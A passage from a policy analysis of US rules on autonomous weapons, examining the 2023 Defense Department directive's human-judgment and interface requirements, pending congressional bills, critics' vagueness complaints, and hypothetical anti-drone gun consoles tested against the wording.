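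The Department has begun to change who will be responsible for its drones. On September 30 Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities". Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo of November 30 set October 1, 2027 as the date for the command's first operations. According to the memo, the Secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation.

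The 2023 directive assigns the duty to design interfaces to a list of officials that does not include the head of the new command. If the command starts developing its own drones, the general policy on interfaces will still apply, but no one in the command will have the specific duty to carry it out unless the new directive adds the command's head to the list.

### What Congress already requires

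Congress has so far asked for information about the policy but has not set its content. The Congressional Research Service lists three such provisions, all in the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly law that sets defense policy.

Section 251 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2024 requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, describe the change and give reasons for it. The committees may learn of a change only after it has taken effect. The duty covers only changes to the directive, so the Department could argue that it need not report a new definition of "weapon system" in its own dictionary, even one that moved targeting software outside the interface clauses.

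Section 1066 of the 2025 act requires yearly reports on autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, and Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires notice of waivers. Both mainly concern weapons that need senior review, so Congress probably learns little from them about an exempt weapon such as the anti-drone gun.

A Secretary could delete every interface clause and still comply with all three laws, as long as a letter explaining the deletion reached the committees within a month. The Department would still have to give a reason, and opponents would have time to act in the next year's bill.

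### The Senate committee's bill

The bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10 goes much further. It would write into law the review process for autonomous weapons, along with standards for human judgment and testing, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). The bill broadly favors autonomous weapons and urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology, the Arms Control Association reports. Most of the relevant text comes from a bill by Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted into its draft.

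The committee kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but would require the Department to ensure that people exercise such judgment, not only to design weapons that allow it. Meeting that requirement would also depend on training, staffing and supervision after the weapon enters service.

The bill most closely matches the directive's interface requirements in the clause on switching functions off. The committee's text requires weapons to let operators supervise them and to include ways to intervene or end an attack. The version from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) also requires that operators keep a means to deactivate systems that show unintended or illegal behavior. This is close to the "Governable" principle in the 2023 directive. With a statute in place, the Department could not abandon that principle by revising its policy.

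The bill also requires "adequate monitoring data" for the people controlling a weapon, which largely overlaps with the directive's requirement for feedback on system status. But the Arms Control Association's account of the bill mentions no requirement that trained operators be able to understand the data. A console could show thirty accurate numbers and still leave the crew unsure whether the gun was free to fire. An evaluator could argue that data nobody can interpret in time is not "adequate", but the directive supports that objection more directly.

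### Senator Kelly's amendment

Part of the committee's text comes from Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona, who introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* on June 4. The committee then adopted his amendment on the same principle. According to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026), the amendment would codify the 2023 directive and override the president's rewrite if it became law. Kelly still voted against the defense bill, which the committee approved 18 to 9.

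A statute would prevail over a conflicting directive, but Kelly's bill does not reproduce the directive, and a rewrite of the directive could delete the words "readily understandable" without contradicting the bill. One paragraph of the bill comes close to the directive's interface clauses. It requires enough information about a weapon's status and "decision logic" for operators to understand, oversee and control its behavior. Under that paragraph, a console that marks a drone as hostile might have to show why the software reached that conclusion, a question the directive leaves open.

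However, the duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable". Several others, including the duty to let operators intervene, apply only "when appropriate given system design". Designers could therefore avoid having to let operators intervene by leaving the radio out of the tank-hunting munition and arguing that its design does not allow intervention. The qualification is sensible because without it the bill would ban many ordinary missiles that nobody can recall, but the bill does not require designers to justify leaving out the radio.

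Kelly's bill also covers different equipment from the directive. It applies to autonomous weapons and to any "artificial intelligence capability" of the Department, which would include AI software used at a headquarters to recommend targets. But it does not mention semi-autonomous weapons, so the display for an AMRAAM missile, which the directive covers, would fall outside the bill unless it used AI. Senator Adam Schiff's proposed *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* is meant to set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

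Kelly's bill would also change who checks a console. The Department could not field certain autonomous weapons unless the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation certified that they allowed "ultimate human responsibility" and had passed reliability tests. This would give the director a veto, whereas at present the director can only report a failure. Hegseth has cut the office's staff to 46 people. The bill would also require new tests after any significant software update, and a redesigned screen would probably count as one.

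Whether the anti-drone gun would need this certificate is unclear. The requirement covers weapons "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets without human supervision". A program office could argue that an operator always supervises the gun. A critic could answer that in automatic mode the gun would keep firing if the operator walked away, so it is capable of working without supervision, whatever the manual requires. If the program office's reading prevailed, the gun would again be exempt from the strictest check.

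The bill mentions human-machine interfaces by name only once, in a provision that would let operators report inadequate ones without fear of reprisal. It would also set up a central record of incidents and near misses, including failures of human-machine interaction that affect an operator's control. If an operator of the gun mistook its mode and noticed just in time, the Department would have to record the event even though nobody was hurt. The committee's bill also includes an incident record. Such a record may be one of the most useful parts of either bill for interfaces, because evaluators now learn about mode errors mainly from tests and accidents.

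### What the House passed, and where the bills stand

The House version mostly tells the Department to revise its own rules. It requires new or revised guidelines for AI that supports or recommends decisions about the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines could apply requirements like the interface clauses to targeting software, but the Department would write them. *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticizes the House for failing to strengthen human control and prefers the Senate committee's approach.

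The full House had passed its version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act by October 15, but the Senate still had only its committee's version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of defense spending, *Defense, 2027*, still cited the Senate version as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). No final act appears to have become law by early December.

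Both chambers must agree on one text, and their negotiators can drop or weaken any provision that differs between the two versions. The president can then sign the act or veto it. The Arms Control Association called the prospects of the autonomous weapons provisions uncertain.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on the interface duties |
|---|---|---|
| Section 251, 2024 act | Law | Congress learns of changes to them |
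| Section 1066, 2025 act | Law until the end of 2029 | None; requires reports on weapons |
| Section 1061, 2026 act | Law | None; requires notice of waivers |
| Senate committee's 2027 bill | No final passage known | Would fix duties on monitoring data and intervention, but apparently not on understandable displays |
| Kelly's separate bill | Sent to committee, which used parts of it | Would fix a qualified duty to give operators information they need to understand and control the weapon |
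| House 2027 bill | Passed the House | Would leave the wording to the Department |

### Whether suppliers can set limits

A company that supplies AI might try to limit its use by contract. In early 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Department use them in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. The Department wanted permission to use them for all lawful purposes and labeled the company a supply-chain risk, a label Anthropic challenged in court. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Department was not publicly known to be using any such model in an autonomous weapon, so the dispute was about a possible future use.

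The June memorandum is meant to close off this source of limits. It requires agencies to ensure, through contract terms or otherwise, that no company can block or disable an AI system American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. A good reason for this is that a crew under attack cannot wait for a supplier's permission. The requirement also means that a supplier who discovered that its software was misleading operators could warn the Department but could not switch the software off. Under this policy, the Department and Congress decide what limits apply.

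### Speed against stability

The administration argues for leaving the policy with the executive because technology changes faster than legislation. The Department could, for example, extend the interface clauses to targeting software with a short amendment, while the same change by statute would need both chambers of Congress and the president to agree. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the new approach as combining advanced AI with responsible use.

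A fixed text can also fit some weapons badly. Kelly's bill calls for manual control when an enemy jams an autonomous weapon, which makes sense for a gun with its operator nearby but is impossible for a munition whose only connection was the jammed radio link. The drafters handled this by adding the words "when appropriate given system design". Such exceptions make a statute more flexible, but they give back to the Department some of the discretion the statute was supposed to remove.

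The argument about speed is weaker than it looks, though. The Department took ten years to clarify the 2012 directive, even though it needed nobody's permission, and as far as outsiders can tell, it missed the president's 90-day deadline. Congress passes a defense authorization act every year and could correct a badly worded provision in the next one.

Yearly revision also causes problems for engineers. If a company signs a contract for a console in 2027 and the service fields the weapon in 2031, the directive will have gone through several reviews by then. A requirement that is dropped in 2029 may return in 2030, after the company has removed the feature that met it. A statute would give the company more reason to design for the requirement from the start.

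Outside scrutiny is the other main argument for legislation. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, accuses the administration of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. That criticism is mainly about surveillance, but the same concern applies to weapons, because the Department that wants them also writes the policy and decides whether it has complied. A bill's text is at least public before it takes effect, and members of Congress must vote on it.

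In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75 percent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. This result is little help in choosing between the existing directive and the Senate bill, because both already promise human judgment in some form. It also does not show whether people want Congress to write the rules for a weapon's interface.

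Congress could avoid much of the conflict by writing the duties in the three interface clauses into law and leaving the numbers to the Department. One sentence could do this for every weapon now under the directive, and the Department could still revise its limits on reaction times or error rates every year. Kelly's bill takes part of this approach. It would give the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation 18 months to publish testing standards for AI in autonomous weapons, including benchmarks for how well people and machines perform together. The standards would not cover a conventional missile console, but they could give evaluators some public figures to use.

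## Are the requirements too vague to constrain a design?

Writing the interface clauses into law would change little if almost any console could satisfy them. Critics have complained about the directive's open-ended wording since 2013, but mostly about the human judgment clause and less about the interface clauses.

### The critics' case

Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, welcomed the reference to human judgment but found the term "appropriate level" unclear. The two groups asked whether a single operator supervising a dozen weapons could meet the standard. They acknowledged a concrete definition was hard to write at that stage, but thought the Department would need one if it pursued ever greater autonomy.

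The Department kept the sentence in 2023, and Human Rights Watch objected that neither version made clear what level of judgment was appropriate or who would determine it. At a briefing that January, an official told campaigners that the Department had removed the word "control" from one passage partly because people kept asking how it differed from "judgment", which the directive still did not define.

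Another criticism is that the Department's own officials interpret the requirements. *Evaluating human control*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons, describes two approaches in the international talks. Some participants want a positive duty of human control, while others would rely on each country's own reviews of new weapons. The directive mixes the two, because it states a duty but lets the Department's officials decide what the duty requires of a particular weapon.

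*Exploring the 2023 U.S. Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* finds that the new text narrowed the human judgment clause. Before formal development, officials now check that people can exercise judgment in the "envisioned" uses of the weapon, although a commander may later use it in other ways. Scharre defends this edit because a weapon's safety can depend heavily on how people use it. The edit also helps evaluators, because testing a console against a described use is much more feasible than testing it against every possible use.

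In May 2026, the Lieber Institute published a warning that the flexible American standard could become "more formal than substantive" without stronger safeguards. Hawley had seen this happen to the older phrase "positive human control" in air defense.

Critics make three claims that need different evidence: that the wording fits almost any design, that the Department judges weapons it wants for itself, and that the requirements have never stopped a weapon, since the Department has never publicly refused one. Even precise requirements would do little if developers checked their own compliance, while vague ones could still constrain developers who feared rejection by an outside reviewer.

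### What the policy's authors and the government reply

The official answer to the complaint about meaning is that one text has to cover very different weapons. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, explains appropriate human judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force, which keeps a person accountable and the attack lawful. He applies this to four cases:

- the Phalanx gun, whose operator switches on the automatic mode;
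- a future air-to-air missile that finds its target with AI and that nobody can recall;
- an uncrewed aircraft that a commander sends to attack enemy bombers;
- an autonomous tank.

In his account, the first three satisfy the requirement. The tank is a harder case because it would face many different situations, so he expects it to have closer human oversight and a narrower mission. As a rule of thumb, he considers autonomy easier to accept on a "cleaner" battlefield, with fewer things to confuse the weapon.

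These four examples show how the clause can apply to different weapons, but none clearly fails it, so an engineer couldn't learn from them what sort of console to avoid. Horowitz does describe a weapon that the Department would have to reject because nobody could use it lawfully, but it would fail the legal review, not the human judgment clause.

The US government's 2018 example of an operator who approves strikes by reflex is more helpful. Article 36 used almost the same example in 2014. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) recounts the group's argument that a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on, with no other information, does not have meaningful control. The US government and one of its critics therefore agree on at least one bad arrangement, so the words have some meaning. They start to disagree when the operator has some information and a little time.

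Other governments have chosen similar language. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes a British policy that calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO principles that call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". This suggests that precise requirements are hard to draft, but all these texts come from governments and alliances that want to keep their options open.

Officials can also reply that the details belong in lower-level documents. The 2023 directive requires the Under Secretary for Policy to issue guidance on implementing it, and Scharre infers that people inside the Department had been asking for such help. Allen of CSIS had suggested a public handbook the year before. This is a good defense of a short directive if someone writes the longer documents, but the public ones on testing still set no pass marks.

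Another defense is that precise rules go out of date. Scharre notes that the 2012 text prescribed particular software testing methods and that the 2023 text lets the Department choose, which he considers important because the technology moves so quickly. The argument is convincing for software tests but weaker for interfaces, because people's reaction times do not change with each generation of software and a crew in 2040 will still need to know whether the gun is in automatic mode.

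The directive contains some firmer limits. Scharre reads the 2023 paragraph on time and geography to mean that the Department cannot field an autonomous weapon with no bounds on either. The commander may choose a large area and a long period, but a designer who gives the weapon no way to stay within them breaks the rule.

### Rules, standards and unpublished decisions

The directive's interface and human judgment clauses are what lawyers call standards, as opposed to rules. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, because a driver can know in advance whether 60 is legal. "Drive with reasonable care" is a standard, because someone has to decide afterwards whether 60 was reasonable on that road in that weather.

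Precise requirements can fail, as vague ones can. In *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad v. Goodman* (1927), the US Supreme Court announced something close to a rule that drivers at railroad crossings had to stop and get out to look if they could not otherwise tell whether a train was near. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, the court backed away from it because a train could arrive while the driver was climbing back in. A rule that an operator must confirm every shot could fail in the same way. It might work well against a slow drone but delay a ship's defenses too long to stop a fast missile.

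A vague rule can leave people unable to tell whether they are complying with it. In the 1990s, Montana law required only a "reasonable and prudent" speed by day. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the state's supreme court overturned the speeding conviction of a man who had driven at 85 miles per hour, because the law did not tell drivers which speeds were legal. The legislature then set a numerical daytime limit again. The directive does not create crimes, so an engineer could not use this argument in court. But a company could make much the same complaint if it finished a console and only then learned that reviewers considered its feedback insufficiently "transparent", because the directive had not told it how transparent the feedback had to be.

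Standards become more definite as people apply them. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer who wants the Department to adopt "meaningful human control", compares that phrase to the reasonable-person standard in the law of accidents. He quotes Charlie Trumbull, a law professor, who points out that the law of war already uses ambiguous terms such as "all feasible precautions" and that states can clarify them through later practice. Practice could also clarify the directive's terms "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "readily understandable".

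The comparison with accident law has a weakness, though, because the Department has published no decision explaining why a weapon's interface passed or failed. Courts worked out what "reasonable care" requires through thousands of decisions, many published with reasons. A manufacturer can read that a court held a competitor liable for a missing guard on a saw and add guards to its own saws.

Even unpublished reviews can partly clarify the requirements. If the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advised on twenty weapons over several years and kept good notes, it could tell the next program that reviewers had rejected a mode indicator hidden in a submenu. Officials with access would then have something like precedent, and the program could write the lesson into its contract.

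But the group advises only programs that ask, and its members change jobs. A company engineer may settle the screen layout long before anyone passes on the lesson. Senior officials make no decisions about exempt weapons such as the anti-drone gun. Outsiders could not check whether reviewers had treated two similar consoles alike or had been more lenient with a weapon that was urgently wanted.

Complete secrecy is probably unnecessary. The Internal Revenue Service publishes its rulings for individual taxpayers after removing identifying details. The Department of Defense could likewise publish a sentence such as "reviewers did not accept a display that showed the firing mode only on request" without naming the weapon or revealing its range.

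Accident investigations are another source of decisions. Holland Michel suggests that investigators judge a user's conduct against a reasonable standard of mindfulness, asking whether the user paid attention and whether they trusted the AI uncritically or dismissed it blindly. This standard would make good judgment more specific, but investigators would apply it to the operator after something has gone wrong. To help a designer, they would also have to ask whether the screen had made attentive use possible.

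### Four consoles

It is better to test the wording of the requirements on particular designs than to ask whether it is vague in general. The four consoles below are imaginary versions of the anti-drone gun's console. The gun has one mode in which it fires only with approval and another in which it fires unless stopped.

| Console | Interface clauses (2023) | Human judgment clause |
|---|---|---|
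| No display of the current mode | Exclude it | Probably excludes it |
| Status recorded only in an engineering log | Exclude it | Probably excludes it |
| Clear display, but two seconds to object | Allow it | Might exclude it, depending on what the commander could decide beforehand |
| Clear display, but one operator for fifty guns | Probably allow it | Might exclude it, depending on how many decisions arrive together |

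#### No display of the mode

Any sensible reading of "system status" seems to include whether the gun may fire by itself. The clause requires the interface to provide feedback, so the program office could not satisfy it by arguing that operators know the mode because they set it. The previous crew may also have been the ones who set it. A labeled switch would be enough if its position always matched the true mode, but without any indication of the mode, the console fails. It probably also fails the clause on understanding, since operators cannot tell whether the gun will hold fire or shoot if they do nothing.

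#### Status in an engineering log

The log contains the right information, but operators cannot use it while a drone is approaching. DiNapoli describes a similar problem aboard the USS John S. McCain. In the minutes before the ship's collision in 2017, the crew was confused about which station had control. The steering log recorded this information, which helped investigators afterwards.

The status clause does not specify who must receive the "transparent feedback", but the sentence begins with the need for operators to make informed decisions, so feedback that only engineers see does not serve its purpose. A program office would have had a better argument for engineer-only feedback under the 2012 wording, "traceable feedback".

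#### Two seconds to object

The third console shows the mode, the next target and a large stop button, but the gun fires two seconds after announcing a target. If trained operators need three seconds to notice a mistake and press stop, most attempts to stop it will come too late. Yet the operators understand the display, see the status and know the procedure, and none of the interface clauses mentions time.

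An evaluator would have to turn to the human judgment clause, and the answer could depend on where the gun is. At a remote base with no friendly aircraft, the commander can decide in advance that anything flying toward the fence at that speed is hostile. The two seconds then matter little, and the console may pass. At an airfield where friendly drones return every few minutes, the commander cannot decide this in advance, so the operator's objection is the only human judgment about a particular drone, and it usually comes too late.

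Informed readers disagree about such weapons. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that the person was "effectively out-of-the-loop". C-RAM is an Army gun that shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. DiNapoli quotes a former operator who thought the human role was reaching the limits of what people can react to, but DiNapoli argues that people can control such a weapon through careful programming and testing. On his view, the third console might be acceptable even at the airfield if tests had shown that the gun rarely mistook a friendly drone for an enemy.

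The gun could also lose its exemption from senior review because of the two-second limit, just as it could because of a disappearing stop button. Officials outside the service would then decide whether to allow the console.

#### One operator for fifty guns

Human Rights Watch's question about a dozen weapons is harder with fifty, but the operator's workload also depends on how often each weapon proposes a shot. Suppose the operator takes three seconds to check each proposed shot. On a quiet day, each gun might propose one shot every ten minutes. Fifty guns would then require five decisions a minute, which take 15 seconds, so the operator would be busy a quarter of the time. In a mass attack, each gun might propose one shot a minute, and the operator would need 150 seconds to check each minute's proposals.

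The 70 percent limit that Cummings and Guerlain proposed after their missile experiment would allow 14 such decisions a minute. With fifty guns, each could propose a shot at most about once every three and a half minutes. One operator might therefore supervise fifty guns along a quiet border but not around a base under attack.

Testing under the interface clauses would reveal the overload only if it measured understanding at that pace, which the directive does not require. The program office could use DiNapoli's reasoning to defend the design under the human judgment clause. He thinks a person can control a swarm of drones without overseeing each one in real time, as long as they get immediate feedback and can correct the swarm, much as someone can stop a microwave when the popcorn burns without controlling each kernel. The comparison works when early mistakes do little harm. If the first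 mistake is a shot at a friendly aircraft, correcting the other 49 guns afterward would not protect its crew from that shot.

The claim that the words have no fixed meaning is therefore wrong for consoles that hide basic information and largely right for questions of time and attention. Tan describes the appropriate level of judgment as a risk calculation that depends on the weapon's function, the time available, the surroundings and how the weapon might fail. The directive does not weight these factors, so two careful evaluators could consider all of them and still disagree about the last two consoles.

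### Whether the requirements have stopped anything

People have drawn opposite conclusions from the lack of any recorded refusals. In 2023, the International Human Rights Clinic argued that the directive was inadequate, partly because the senior review appeared never to have been used. In 2022, Allen had written that no organization in the Department had even tried to go through the review, and called this perhaps the strongest proof of how rigorous it was. He counted 11 additional requirements that three very senior people had to agree were met.

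The record does not show whether the requirements affect design. Officials may have no reason to refuse a console because engineers have already added a mode display to meet the requirements, but there would also be no refusals if the requirements did nothing. Determining which is true would take early drawings, specifications and test reports that show whether anyone changed a console because of the directive, and none appear to be public.

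The claim that the Department judges itself is better supported, since the senior reviewers and the services all belong to it. Vague wording makes this problem worse, because an official can call a doubtful console "readily understandable" and approve it without contradicting any record. If the requirement were a three-second limit and the test report gave 4.1 seconds, the official could still approve the console but would have to override a written result.

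### The complaint that the directive discouraged development

Horowitz makes nearly the opposite complaint. He writes that before the 2023 update many people inside the Department believed autonomous weapons were prohibited, and that such myths have created "imaginary — and then real — barriers" to developing them. One documented example is Pelini, the colonel who thought policy required a human to authorize each engagement by a counter-drone weapon.

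Some outsiders read the first version of the directive in a similar way. Human Rights Watch described it in 2013 as "in effect a moratorium" on fully autonomous weapons, with the possibility of waivers. So campaigners who found the directive too weak believed, like the officers who found it too strict, that it forbade more than it did.

If Horowitz is right, the directive constrained behavior partly because it was unclear. A cautious officer who is unsure what is allowed may avoid anything near the limit. On Michael Klare's account, the 2023 revision made the directive less restrictive by making it more precise. Klare, of the Arms Control Association, told Breaking Defense that the 2012 text had been more ambiguous and that the clearer 2023 procedure was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light".

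But there is little evidence that the effect was large. Horowitz helped to run the policy and was well placed to hear what people believed, but his article does not name a weapon that a service abandoned because of the myth. He also writes that some of the technology was science fiction when the first version came out in 2012, which is another reason for slow development. This doesn't explain every case, since the Harpy had been attacking radars without individual approval long before then.

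Even a large effect would be weak evidence about the interface clauses. The officers on record worried about a supposed ban or a supposed requirement for a human in the loop, not about "transparent feedback". The mistake may still have affected some screens indirectly. A team that believed a person had to approve every shot would design a console for approving shots, and might give the operator more information than the directive required. The team would lose that reason for the design once it learned that the directive didn't require a person to approve every shot.

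Horowitz also argues that the directive mostly gathers requirements that weapons developers should already be meeting, so following it is no undue burden. That is a fair answer to officers who fear the directive, but it partly supports the critics, because if the directive only restates other duties, it excludes few designs by itself. The interface clauses probably do add a constraint when a weapon's contract leaves out the human engineering standard, because there may then be no other rule that clearly requires the console to show the mode.

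### What more exact wording would look like

Senator Schiff's Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act, introduced in the U.S. Senate in June 2026, rewrites the interface clauses in somewhat firmer language. The last column of the table goes further and gives example wording specific enough that a tester could measure compliance.

| Subject | Directive (2023) | Schiff's bill | A measurable version |
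|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts next | Showing this is one optional way to be understandable | The interface must separate the operator's actions from the weapon's | In tests, 95 percent of trained operators correctly name the next action |
| Status | "transparent feedback" | Timely feedback to operators "in real time or near-real time", including the quality of the data | Every control screen shows the mode, and a change appears within half a second |
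| Stopping | Clear procedures to deactivate functions | Clear procedures to "terminate, and disable" all functions | The time to object is at least as long as 95 percent of trained operators need |
| Workload | No requirement | No requirement | Testers use the heaviest load the service plans for |

Schiff's wording would exclude the engineering log more plainly than the directive does, because it specifies that operators must receive the feedback. It would not settle the cases of the two-second console or the fifty guns. It also applies only to weapons that use AI to generate, prioritize, recommend or engage targets, so it would not cover a gun with conventional software.

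The measurable version would exclude the two-second console if operators need three seconds, and the fifty guns if one person fails at the planned load. It sets no single time limit for all weapons, so a slow drone and a fast missile can have different limits. The Department would still have to choose the 95 percent figure, but it would do so once and openly, instead of leaving each program to choose its own.

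The first drawback is the number of operators needed for testing. Demonstrating a 95 percent success rate would again take at least 59, and a small program without that many would need a lower standard, a delay or an exception.

A strict rule on how much time operators must have to object could also bar existing ship defenses. A Phalanx crew may never have three seconds to examine each target, yet the weapon has protected ships for decades. The Department could let a service declare that it does not rely on the operator's objection and show instead that the commander can judge well enough beforehand. But such a weapon would no longer fit the definition of operator-supervised, so the Department would also have to rewrite the exemption.

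Numerical requirements also encourage programs to meet the number rather than its purpose. A program could train operators on the exact raids used in the test, or display the mode on every screen in letters that are hard to read in sunlight. Publishing the figures might also help an enemy, which could send five drones if it knew that an operator can handle only four in 15 seconds. The Department could publish the form of the requirement and keep each weapon's values secret, but outsiders would then have to trust that the values were demanding.

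The exact wording of the lost-communications rule, which the Department dropped in 2023, made it easy to test but also inflexible. Schiff's bill would restore the rule and extend it from semi-autonomous to autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, so that none of them could choose new targets after losing the link. But Horowitz considers autonomous weapons increasingly critical because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications, and the rule would restrict the weapons in those conditions.

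Even this wording leaves room for argument, because the bill's list of targets that an operator must have selected includes "general classes or specific types of targets". A service could claim that an operator who chose "tanks" before launch had selected a class, so the munition may attack any tank it finds. A critic would answer that the list also includes individual targets, and that nobody selected the particular tank being attacked.
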